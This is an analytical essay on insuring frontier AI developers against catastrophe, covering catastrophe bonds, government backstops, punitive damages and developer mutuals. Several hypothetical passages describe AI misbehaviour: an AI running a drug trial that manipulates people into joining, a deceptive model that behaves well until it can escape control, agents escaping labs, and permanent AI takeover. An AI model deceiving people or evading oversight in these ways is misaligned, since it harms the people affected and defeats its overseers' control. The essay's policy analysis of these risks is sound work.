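Suppose a developer's true expected loss is $20 million a year, and each insurer is equally likely to estimate half of that, the right amount, or double. A single insurer would estimate $23 million on average, which is slightly too high. If five insurers bid their estimates and the developer takes the lowest, the winning bid has an 87% chance of being only $10 million. An insurer that wins with that bid would lose an average of $10 million a year, even though it was no worse at estimating than its rivals.

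Experienced insurers can protect themselves by bidding above their estimates when they are unsure. In his 2024 paper on nuclear insurance, Trout suggests this is probably why insurers charge extra for uncertainty. A newcomer that hasn't learned to do this will win a lot of business at first, and the AI insurance market has many newcomers.

Trout thinks AI developers also suffer from the winner's curse, because the most successful ones are likely to be those that underestimate the risks most. Insurance should help, since a developer would pay a premium based on someone else's estimate of those risks. It would help much less if the most optimistic developer could buy from the most optimistic insurer.

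American nuclear insurers mostly avoided the winner's curse by selling liability cover through a pool, which had no rivals to underbid it. The best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster therefore comes from a market largely free of it. AI insurers could also form a pool, but then no rival would undercut them if they charged too much.

Refunds are a partial solution. American Nuclear Insurers returns some of its premiums after ten years if claims have been low. An AI pool could charge developers as though the odds were 1 in 100 and return most of the money set aside for claims if no disaster came. Chernick and colleagues calculated that at 1980 interest rates, a dollar refunded in ten years was worth only 34 cents to a nuclear operator. At an interest rate of 4%, it would be worth 68 cents, so refunds would offset more of a cautious price. The pool would still need $2 billion available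 from the first day, and developers couldn't recover the cost of keeping it available.

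## How large an AI catastrophe could insurance pay for?

The largest policies that insurers write, for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators, pay a few billion dollars each. A company can combine several, but Trout thinks about $20 billion is the most anyone can assemble. An AI developer probably couldn't get close to that today. Trout expects insurers to stop offering catastrophe cover for AI not far above $500 million.

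Suppose an AI disaster causes $1 trillion of harm and the developer is liable for all of it.

| Cover | Amount | Share of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks | $300 million | 0.03% |
| The catastrophe policy Trout suggests | $2 billion | 0.2% |
| All layers of American nuclear liability cover | About $16 billion | 1.6% |
| The most one company can assemble | $20 billion | 2% |

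American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. Surplus is what insurers have left after setting aside money for the claims they expect. This money backs every house, car and factory they insure. Trout roughly estimates that the limits on all those policies add up to $30 trillion to $45 trillion, or 27 to 41 times the surplus. Insurers can promise that much because houses don't all burn down in the same year. If they paid $1 trillion for one AI disaster, they would have about $100 billion left for the next hurricane season, so Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe could be too big for the whole industry is reasonable.

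A liability policy would also leave much of the damage uncovered. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including lost economic output. Only about $56 billion of that was direct loss of life and property, and most of the rest came from frightened people changing what they did and bought. The report warns that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars. A developer wouldn't normally owe damages to every restaurant that lost customers in the slump, so its insurer wouldn't cover those losses, however high the policy's limit.

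*Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes that private insurers could pay for a disaster costing in the low tens of billions, though with some strain. Anything larger would need money from other sources.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than insurers do, and insurers already use some of it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, proposes catastrophe bonds for AI.

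Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover. It sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of bonds to hedge funds and other investors and keeps the money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly sum called the coupon, much as it would pay a premium. If no disaster happens before the bonds end, the investors get their $100 million back. If one does, some or all of the money pays for the damage. The money is set aside in advance, so the payout doesn't depend on an insurer's ability to pay.

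Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Investors would want the coupon to cover that loss and pay another four to six times as much for taking a risk that nobody understands well, so it would be 10% to 14%.

The contract also needs a trigger, a precise statement of what counts as a disaster. If the trigger is a court award, the payout will match what the developer owes, but the victims may wait years for it. Using a measurable event as the trigger would make the payout faster. Reti and Weil's example is an AI system that gets hold of more than a set amount of resources on its own. But such a trigger might go off after a harmless incident and miss a deadly one. A bond could instead pay out when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. That avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but careful developers would help pay for losses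 that careless ones cause.

Reti and Weil suggest that if a measurable failure occurred, the money could move into escrow and stay there until a court confirmed that the developer was liable. This would protect the money, but the victims would still have to wait for the court.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year at first, their $50 million would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same coupon, a market that size would cost the five developers about $500 million a year in total, and the bonds would cover no more than 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss.

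### Who would rate the developers?

Reti and Weil want the bonds to make developers safer as well as to pay for damage. Each developer would pay a base coupon plus a surcharge that depends on its score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, which would rate how safely it works. The index doesn't exist yet, but they think an industry consortium or a standards body could build it from the work of groups that already test models, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. They also mention AVERI, a new institute that aims to advance the auditing of frontier AI.

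The proposal gives no figure for the surcharge. If a bad score raised the coupon from 10% to 14% on $100 million of bonds, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year. Anthropic took in about that much every half hour in the third quarter of 2026. The surcharge would have to be much larger, or apply to far more cover, before a rich developer noticed it.

The bonds also lack the confidentiality that makes an insurer attractive to a secretive developer. Investors won't buy a bond they can't judge, so the AI Frontiers proposal would have developers publish measures of their technical and operational risks and let outside auditors check them. Reti and Weil count this as an advantage, and for the public it probably is one. But a company as secretive as Safe Superintelligence would have little reason to agree to the disclosure.

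The people who set the scores wouldn't lose money if the scores were wrong, either. Reti and Weil compare the index with credit ratings, which isn't very reassuring given the rating agencies' record before 2008. A good index would need funding from someone other than the developers it rates.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely bring down the stock market. An AI disaster would probably bring down the shares of AI companies, so many buyers of AI catastrophe bonds would lose money on their bonds and their shares at the same time. Some hedge funds could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, as Reti and Weil suggest, but they would presumably want a higher coupon to cover the cost.

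If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take this as a sign that AI is riskier than developers or regulators had assumed. That may be right, but investors might also stay away because they didn't trust the trigger or couldn't understand the audits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more cautious about what the bonds could achieve. It notes that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, because setting aside the full payout in advance is expensive, and that somebody would still have to assess each developer, which is costly.

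### Could developers cover one another?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests that frontier developers could insure one another through a mutual insurer, or that a law could make the others pay whatever a bankrupt developer still owed its victims. American nuclear operators already share the cost of a large accident in roughly this way.

Splitting a failed developer's debt among other AI developers could raise more than the insurance market can. If one developer failed while still owing $100 billion and five others split the debt equally, each would pay $20 billion. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could pay that, but a smaller company might fail as well. If the debt were $1 trillion, each would owe $200 billion, and even Anthropic couldn't pay its share from cash.

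After an AI disaster, the surviving developers might also lose customers and investors just as they had to pay for the damage. Nuclear operators, by contrast, kept selling electricity after Three Mile Island, and they can share the cost of an accident across 95 reactors.

Some of these proposals cap what a developer can owe. In his 2024 paper on nuclear insurance, Trout argued for a cap well above what a developer could pay by itself, but doubted that raising it much beyond $200 billion would make anyone more careful. He thought developers would run out of useful precautions and respond to a higher cap only by scaling back their work. He gave no evidence for the $200 billion figure. If the danger is that large, scaling back might be the right response.

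### Government backstops

A government can promise more than any insurer because it doesn't have to set the money aside first. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. An insurer would have to keep $1 trillion available, and if that cost it 4% a year, it would need another $40 billion a year. The US government could wait and borrow the money if the disaster happened. The $1 trillion would be about 3% of annual US GDP.

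The United States set up a government backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002, through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, after insurers had stopped covering terrorism. The Act requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack, each insurer pays a deductible based on its premiums, and if the damage is extreme, the government pays most of the rest (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Suppose an insurer owes $1.2 billion, its deductible is $200 million, and the government pays 80% of the remaining $1 billion. The government pays $800 million and the insurer pays $400 million.

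If total insured losses are below a threshold set by law, the Treasury then has to recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums. Above it, taxpayers may bear the cost. Either way, the insurers that took the most risk pay the government no more in advance than other insurers do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the programme a straight subsidy and says there is evidence that it has caused moral hazard.

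Carpenter and his co-authors are more interested in an annual Treasury exercise that requires insurers to estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane exploded over data centres in Virginia while malware disabled a large cloud provider. Estimated losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. More than 700 insurers may have taken part in 2017, and the whole programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

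Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same for AI disasters. This seems well worth the money. But insurers in these exercises estimate what a disaster would cost if it happened, so the results would help a government decide how much cover to provide but not how much to charge for it.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI developers' liability for a disaster and charge them a mandatory fee for each training run of a model above a certain size. The fee would be based on an agency's estimates of how bad various disasters would be and on a yearly survey of experts, including the developers' own, about how likely they were.

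Developers would want to give low risk estimates, so Trout would pay people for their answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the other experts will say. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If experts expect 10% of the group to put the risk above 1 in 1,000, and 25% actually do, those who gave that answer earn more. In theory, people then earn the most by answering honestly, as long as they believe that most of the others are honest too. Trout would make sure that most of the experts were independent, and he might ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

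This could suit a secretive developer. Its staff could say how dangerous they thought a model was without revealing how it worked, and no inspector would have to visit. Trout also thinks it would be cheaper than inspection. But he admits that the method needs more testing. A company with billions of dollars at stake would also have more reason to cheat than most people in an experiment.

A bigger problem is that the fee might not reward care. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators once paid the government, which depended only on a plant's power output, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. The fee he proposes would depend on how much computing power a developer used. In his sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained on a given amount of it. Two developers with models of the same size would pay the same, even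 if only one had a decent security team. The survey could cover each developer's safeguards, but independent experts couldn't assess them without seeing them, so the scheme would again need an inspector.

Some people will object to any backstop. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks why public money should stand behind a private company's risks when its products, unlike vaccines, don't clearly benefit everyone. She also notes that AI disasters can cross borders, and a US programme might not pay victims in other countries. Trout answers the first objection by arguing that governments are already exposed, because they will help victims and rescue important industries whatever they say beforehand. If taxpayers will pay for the disaster anyway, it seems better to charge developers for the risk first.

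### When nobody is left to claim

Insurance could not pay for human extinction. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody would be alive to sue. Trout adds that a government couldn't pay for extinction any more than a company could.

An insurer might willingly sell extinction cover, since it would collect premiums every year and never pay a claim. It would have no reason to inspect developers, and competition would push the price towards zero. A government would therefore have to set the premium, which could only act as a tax that makes a dangerous training run cost more before it starts. This would be a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity is expected to do to other people.

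A tax on extinction risk would be very hard to set. Suppose the government values each of the world's eight billion lives at $1 million and ignores future generations. A training run with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone should then be taxed $80 billion, and one with a 1 in 10 million chance should be taxed $800 million. Trout cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades. Even the lower figure is about 0.35% a year, which would make the tax $28 trillion a year, nearly as much as the whole American economy produces. A tax that high would amount to a ban, and a government that believed the estimate should probably just ban the training runs.

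A developer's managers have a reason to be careful, because they would die along with everyone else, but this may not remove the need for a tax. They would be a handful of the eight billion victims, and they may become extremely rich if nothing goes wrong, so they could accept a risk that the rest of the world wouldn't. They may also be too optimistic.

The government wouldn't have to keep the money for claims, so Trout proposes spending it on safety research. He suggests quadratic financing, which favours projects that many developers support. If four developers each gave a project $250,000, the government would add $3 million, but it would add nothing if one developer gave the whole $1 million. Research that all the developers need, but none wants to pay for alone, would get the most government money.

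Losing control of AI differs from extinction because people might survive it. An ordinary policy can pay if an AI agent escapes and its developer shuts it down a week later, since victims can sue. But if AI systems take over permanently, surviving victims may have no court that can enforce a judgment, and perhaps no insurer or bank. A catastrophe bond with a measurable trigger might pay out early on, while banks still worked. That money could help pay for repairs if people regained control, but would be little use if they didn't. A policy against permanent loss of control therefore has almost the same weakness as one against extinction, which is that neither the developer nor its insurer expects anyone to collect.

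### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes using smaller accidents that could have been much worse to charge developers for the uninsurable risks they took, while they can still pay. The charge would take the form of punitive damages, which courts can already award beyond the victim's losses to punish or deter.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them become seriously ill. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. The volunteers' own losses might be fairly small, but the accident shows that somebody released a system that deceives people to achieve its goals. A more capable system with the same flaw might do far more harm.

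Suppose the worst outcome would cost $10 trillion, and a court decides that the accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending that way. The punitive damages would be $10 billion. If the court puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, the damages would be $1 billion. Nobody knows how to tell these two cases apart, and Weil wants safety researchers to work on the problem.

The idea also depends on having enough near misses. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, the damages for each need to cover only a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost, so Weil estimates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $20 billion, they could cover a catastrophe of $20 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they could cover $200 billion. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release instead.

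The most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings. Weil says that a system that understood its situation better might behave well until it could escape human control. Developers of clumsy systems would pay for the near misses those systems caused, while the developer of a patient, deceptive system would pay nothing until it was too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Trout also objects that courts have never used punitive damages this way, and that doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's own losses, and $10 billion could easily be hundreds of times what the volunteers lost. Trout expects courts' estimates to vary wildly, so a developer might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety work. He thinks a fee set in advance would make it clearer to developers which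 dangers to reduce.

Some American states, including California, don't let insurers pay punitive damages. Where that rule applies, an insurer has no reason to look for the dangers that punitive damages are meant to deter. If lawmakers changed the rule, the insurer would have a strong reason to look, but it might refuse to sell a policy that covered damages based on a jury's guess about the risk of a world-ending catastrophe.

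### Do small and large disasters have the same causes?

Insurance against ordinary disasters might still make the worst ones less likely. Trout expects this to the extent that the two are correlated. It works well for nuclear reactors, where small and large accidents often begin the same way, with too little cooling of the fuel. An insurer that makes an operator maintain its cooling pumps therefore helps prevent both.

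For some AI dangers, the same precautions probably reduce the risk of both insurable losses and catastrophes too large to insure. A thief who steals a model might use it for fraud or to help build a biological weapon, and the same security would prevent both. An agent that escapes from a test could do $10 million of damage or $10 trillion. Suppose better containment costs $5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. An insurer with a $2 billion policy would save an average of $10 million a year in claims, so it will want the containment, and everyone else gets some protection from the worst escapes for free.

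Other precautions only help against the worst disasters. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million a year on research to detect a model that is pretending to be well behaved, and this would halve a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The world's expected losses would fall by $500 million a year. The insurer's would fall by only $100,000, because it can't lose more than $2 billion. The insurer would be foolish to insist on the research, and the developer might well skip it.

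Exclusions can also remove an insurer's financial reason to require protection against the excluded harms. An insurer that won't pay for biological attacks may ask only for enough security to prevent fraud.

A precaution can even prevent small accidents while making a large one more likely. A developer could train a model until it no longer misbehaved in ways people noticed, without changing its goals. There would be fewer claims, but also fewer warnings. An insurer that looked only at claims would probably offer the developer a discount.

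## Would compulsory insurance make AI developers more careful?

If a law made every frontier developer buy insurance, each would have an insurer with a reason to inspect it. But each could also pass some of the cost of its accidents to that insurer, which would weaken its own incentive to prevent them. Developers would become more careful overall only if the insurers' efforts outweighed this moral hazard.

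### Insurers as private regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than a government. A regulator has to learn how dangerous an activity is, decide which precautions are worth their cost and check that people take them. Insurers already do much of this to set their prices, and they lose money if they do it badly. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out in their Cato Institute article that government regulators don't earn more for doing it well.

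According to Trout, for example, car insurers jointly paid for an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, and they lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers mostly use inspections and deductibles to offset the carelessness that insurance itself causes. An insurer that only restores its customers' original level of care hasn't regulated them. Insurers have little reason to go further, because once one has taught a customer to be safer, a rival that paid for none of the teaching can offer that customer a lower premium.

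Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that insurers can profit from danger. When cyber insurers pay ransoms, for example, the money helps hackers attack more companies, which then want insurance. Trout notes that other scholars doubt insurers increase risks on purpose.

### Trout's test

Trout's test compares the care a company takes with insurance to the care it would take without it. Suppose an uninsured developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident, though precautions worth their cost would reduce that to 0.4%. Once insured, the developer takes less care, and the chance rises to 1.2%. If the insurer's inspections then lower it to 0.7%, insurance has reduced expected harm by $6 million a year. If they lower it only to 1.1%, insurance has increased expected harm by $2 million a year.

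Compulsory insurance can make a developer more careful only if the developer would otherwise take too little care. The usual argument that they would is that developers are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for all the harm they might be held liable for. Trout used to make this argument, but after looking at developers' finances he decided this wasn't the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

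He now puts more weight on competition between developers. It makes them fix faults that annoy customers, such as invented facts, because the company with the most reliable model wins business. But few customers would pay extra for a model that was less likely to escape from a laboratory and attack a stranger's computers. Start-ups also tend to fear running out of money more than a rare disaster.

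Trout's evidence that developers neglect the risk of catastrophes is suggestive but not strong. He cites press reports of rushed tests for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband a team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give safety research more priority. The survey doesn't measure how much developers spend or what the extra research would achieve. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, so developers don't always put speed first.

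The race also discourages research that would help everyone. Suppose a better way to contain AI agents would cost $60 million to develop and save each of six developers $20 million in expected damages. No developer would pay for it alone, especially if its rivals could copy the result. An insurer that covered all six would save $120 million in claims, so it would pay for the research.

This is why Trout thinks a single insurer could do more than several competing ones. He cites a study of Swiss building insurance finding that monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses. He doesn't expect premiums alone to slow the race, because a developer would still weigh the same costs against the same prize. But an insurer doesn't care which customer wins, so it can hold all of them to a minimum standard.

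### Evidence from drivers, fuel tanks and oil wells

Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and Trout reports that those who did became about 30% safer still. This is encouraging because it means monitoring improved people's driving as well as revealing who drove well. But all of these drivers already had insurance, so the study shows the benefit of adding monitoring to insurance, and doesn't show that insured drivers take more care than uninsured ones.

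A study of underground fuel tanks has the same limitation. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) examined 14 years of leaks. During that period, one state stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners closed or replaced them, and leaks fell by more than 20%. This is good evidence that risk-based prices reduce leaks, but the study compares private insurance with a public fund rather than with no insurance.

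Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas producers in Texas is more relevant. Small producers could avoid paying for environmental damage by going bankrupt, until the state required them to prove that someone would pay. Their environmental record then improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. This supports compulsory insurance for companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. It is less relevant to Anthropic, which could pay a $20 billion judgment from cash.

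Other studies found that insurance made people less careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) used changes in American states' insurance laws to estimate the effect of car insurance, and found that wider cover led to more traffic deaths. In China, Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) found signs that companies with pollution liability insurance became worse at protecting the environment, though Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023) found a weak improvement at best.

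Trout attributes the difference to the size of the accidents. He thinks insurance works badly for frequent small leaks and well for rare large ones, because insurers examine large policies much more closely. Insiders told him that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. He also cites an experiment in which insurance reduced people's care less when the danger was very unlikely, perhaps because they hadn't been thinking about it anyway.

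The fuel tanks don't fit this explanation well. Yin and his co-authors estimated that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in one state in eight years, so the leaks were not rare catastrophes. With both the drivers and the fuel tanks, the insurer could see the risk and charge for it. An AI insurer can't yet do that reliably, so these studies probably show the most it could achieve.

### Fewer lawsuits or fewer accidents?

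A liability insurer saves money when its customer has fewer accidents, and also when the victims lose in court. Shauhin Talesh studied insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims. He found that they mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits, which isn't the same as treating employees fairly.

Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million of harm, and victims who had to prove carelessness would win 60% of the time. The insurer expects to pay $3 million a year. It could spend $300,000 a year on lawyers who would cut the victims' chance of winning to 40%, which would reduce its expected payouts by $1 million a year. It could also spend $1.2 million a year on containment that would halve the chance of an accident.

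| | What halving the chance of an accident saves each year |
|---|---|
| The public and the developer together | $2.5 million |
| The insurer, if victims win 60% of the time | $1.5 million |
| The insurer, if victims win 40% of the time | $1 million |

The insurer would gain from paying for containment before it hires the lawyers, but would lose $200,000 a year by doing so afterwards. Containment would still be well worth its cost to everyone else. If the developer had to pay for any harm it caused, however careful it had been, containment would save the insurer the full $2.5 million.

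The no-fault rule that Trout favours would probably matter more than most details of the policy, because insurers would gain much less from a better legal defence.

### Two kinds of mandate

Trout compares a law he thinks would achieve little with one he thinks would work.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many AI developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
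| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | No exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for biological, chemical or nuclear harm |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum | A high rating, such as an A from AM Best |

Under the broad law, Trout expects several specialist insurers to compete for customers. They would sell limited cover and adjust their prices as claims came in, because they could learn from a few $10 million losses without being ruined. They would spread their effort across thousands of small policies. The largest developers would satisfy the law by insuring themselves through captives, so no outsider would have a new reason to inspect them.

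Under the narrow law, insurers would have to study the danger in advance rather than learn from claims, because one claim could cost $2 billion.

The premium might matter little to a rich developer. A policy with a $2 billion limit, priced at 10% of that limit, would cost $200 million a year, about what Anthropic took in every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. As with nuclear power, the insurer's main leverage would be its ability to refuse cover, because the developer couldn't lawfully operate without it.

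The law would also have to define a frontier developer by its computing power rather than its revenue, or it would not cover Safe Superintelligence. The duty to insure would need to begin before the training run rather than when a product goes on sale.

### Who would sell a $2 billion policy?

Trout expects private cover to run out not far above $500 million, so probably nobody would insure against much larger losses at first. Insurers normally enter a new market by selling small policies and learning from the claims. When they can't start small, they tend to stay out, as they did with early nuclear power.

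If the law required insurance that nobody sold, developers would have to shut down, which Trout calls a pyrrhic victory. Weil is less worried about the cost, and says the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford its premium. That is true if the premium reflects the danger. But much of the price of catastrophe cover pays for keeping money available for claims, so even a careful developer might find the price too high.

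Trout would let developers form a mutual and insure one another. If they failed to, the government would make insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association like the nuclear pool. If 100 insurers shared a $2 billion policy equally, each would risk $20 million, which a large insurer could lose without much trouble.

He thinks the mutual would be cheaper because it would return any surplus to its members. He also thinks it would do more to prevent accidents, because its customers own it and would gain directly from fewer losses. They also know the technology and could lend engineers to the mutual.

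Most of the well-known cases of insurers making their customers safer involve mutuals, but many mutuals could choose their members. Zachariah Allen's, for example, admitted only well-protected mills. A compulsory AI mutual would have to accept each frontier developer or put it out of business, so its members might well be less careful than Allen's.

### A mutual for frontier developers

Trout developed the idea with AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026). They argue that ordinary lawsuits are a poor way to learn from accidents. Courts are slow, and most cases end in a settlement written by lawyers instead of an investigation by experts.

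The developers' mutual insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. If an agent escaped from one laboratory, engineers who ran similar experiments at other laboratories could find out why, and every member could fix the same weakness. The other members would have a financial reason to take part, since they would all help pay for the next escape.

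Shipowners have insured one another in this way since 1855, after a British law exposed them to claims that ordinary insurers didn't want to cover. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) explains that shipowners sit on the boards of their insurance clubs, but professional managers assess the ships and handle claims. It also explains that a club can charge more or refuse cover if a member ignores its safety rules.

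Twelve mutual insurance clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million, buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion, and can call on one another for up to about $9 billion. That is more than four times the policy Trout suggests for an AI developer, so a mutual can be large enough. But Afroze wants similar pools for businesses that sell or use AI agents, and there are far more of those businesses than frontier developers.

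### Making rivals pay

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, by Benjamin Gil Friedman, develops the idea of making developers pay what a failed rival still owes, whether or not those developers have formed a mutual. American insurers already protect one another's customers in a similar way, through state associations that pay claims when an insurer fails.

Each rival would owe a share in proportion to its own riskiness. Suppose one rival's share of an unpaid debt would be $20 billion, and the disaster that would create the debt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. That rival has an expected loss of $20 million a year from another developer's laboratory, so it might sensibly spend a few million dollars a year to make that laboratory safer.

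The plan does less to change the behavior of the developer that causes the disaster, because that company still loses only its own assets. It becomes more careful only if its rivals can put pressure on it, and Friedman's rule alone gives them no right to enter its offices or stop its experiments.

Taking more care might not reduce a developer's share either. Friedman suggests estimating each developer's risk from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue, so a developer that doubled its security team would owe the same share as before.

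Friedman expects developers to respond by making agreements with one another, perhaps including a mutual. He notes that many of the largest American law firms own mutuals together even though they compete for clients. His rule could therefore give developers a reason to create the insurer that Trout, Kvist and Dattani want, and the mutual's contracts could provide for the inspections that his rule lacks. He also says the rule could be combined with ordinary insurance, so that rivals would pay only after the policy's limit was reached.

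### Rivals' secrets

Both plans would give developers a reason to inspect one another's laboratories. If six developers each inspected the other five, there would be 30 inspections. A mutual insurer could inspect each developer once, for a total of six. But it couldn't keep each member's secrets from the others if it borrowed their engineers to investigate one another's accidents.

The mutual could use its own permanent staff instead, and send the other members only the lesson from each incident. That would protect secrets better but lose some of the expertise that makes a mutual attractive. A joint underwriting association has no developers on its board, so I think a company as private as Safe Superintelligence would accept one more readily.

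Developers are willing to cooperate to some extent. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working with its two main rivals on steps to address safety problems. Discussing shared problems requires much less of developers than showing a competitor an unreleased model.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or limit what they sell. A safety standard that made all six developers delay their next models could look like such an agreement, even if everyone involved had good motives. Refusing to insure a developer could be worse, because if insurance were compulsory, five companies could shut down the sixth by voting to deny it cover.

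A 1945 federal law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules where states regulate it, but it doesn't exempt boycotts or coercion. The law might protect a mutual whose members set premiums together, but it would be much less certain to protect an agreement about when members could train or release models.

Afroze proposes that lawmakers give AI insurance pools a qualified immunity. Lawmakers could let members share accident data and agree on security requirements, but require a public agency to approve any rule that delayed a model and to hear appeals from developers that lost their cover. The agency would need staff who understood the technology, which weakens one of Weil's arguments for insurance, that the government could oversee it without much expertise in AI.

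### Too few members

Insurance works best when many customers share a loss. If six developers split a $2 billion claim equally, each pays about $333 million. If the developer that caused the accident goes bankrupt, the other five pay $400 million each. Reinsurers could take some of the cost, but they would worry about the same few companies.

Equal shares would also create a lot of moral hazard. A rich developer without insurance would have to pay the whole $2 billion, but as one of six equal members it would pay only a sixth. Its rivals would then have to watch it closely enough to make up for its weaker incentive to be careful. The mutual could restore some of that incentive by making the member that caused the loss pay a large deductible, or a higher premium for years afterwards.

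In a mutual insurer with few members, nobody can be careless unnoticed. Six AI developers could know one another better than shipowners' clubs can know every ship. But the mutual might hesitate to punish a large member whose money it needed.

### Agreeing on low standards

Trout identifies a way that a monopoly insurer could make developers less safe. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with others in its industry. If one of six developers installs an excellent monitoring system and proves that it works, the other five may look negligent for not having it. An insurer that covers all six might prefer that nobody install it.

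Under a negligence rule, the mutual would want every member to meet the industry's standard but might resist raising it. Developers would also have reason to resist, since a lower standard saves them money and time. If developers had to pay for accidents regardless of fault, a better monitoring system would simply reduce claims, and the mutual would want all six to install it.

Requiring the mutual to keep a high financial rating would discourage it from charging too little. It wouldn't necessarily make the safety standards strict, because a rating mainly measures whether an insurer can pay its claims. A government could set minimum standards itself and let the mutual go beyond them.

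### Would insurance replace regulation?

Trout thinks it is reasonable to worry that lawmakers might treat a private insurer as a reason not to create a public regulator. But he says private rules can also help bring about public ones, as they did with airbags. He adds that industries often regulate themselves better when they fear the government will step in. That suggests a credible regulator is worth keeping even if the mutual works well.

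Compulsory insurance inherits many of the gaps in liability law. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) explains that courts can't easily deal with harms such as election interference, where nobody can trace one person's loss to one developer. A liability insurer has no claims to prevent in such cases. An essay on tort law in Lawfare concludes that a country that had to choose between lawsuits and an agency to govern frontier AI should probably choose the agency.

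Weil also warns that a strict enough liability law could drive development abroad. Victims could still sue, but they might not be able to collect if the developer had few assets in their country. Liability also constrains governments less, since they can often exempt themselves from lawsuits and their officials don't pay the damages, so a state-run AI project might never need an insurer.

A developers' mutual would probably lobby too. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found insurers had surprisingly little influence. This is only partly reassuring, because the mutual would also represent some of the world's richest companies, which already try to shape the law themselves. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic presented members of Congress with its own draft bill in October 2026.

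### The law in December 2026

No American federal or state law appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. States have mostly asked for information and outside checks. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Connecticut's new verification pilot doesn't require insurance either.

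Self-driving cars are the closest thing to an exception. California has long required companies that test them to show they can pay $5 million in damages, but lets them self-insure. This is a small example of the shallow, permissive law Trout warns about, though car crashes are common enough for insurers to learn from.

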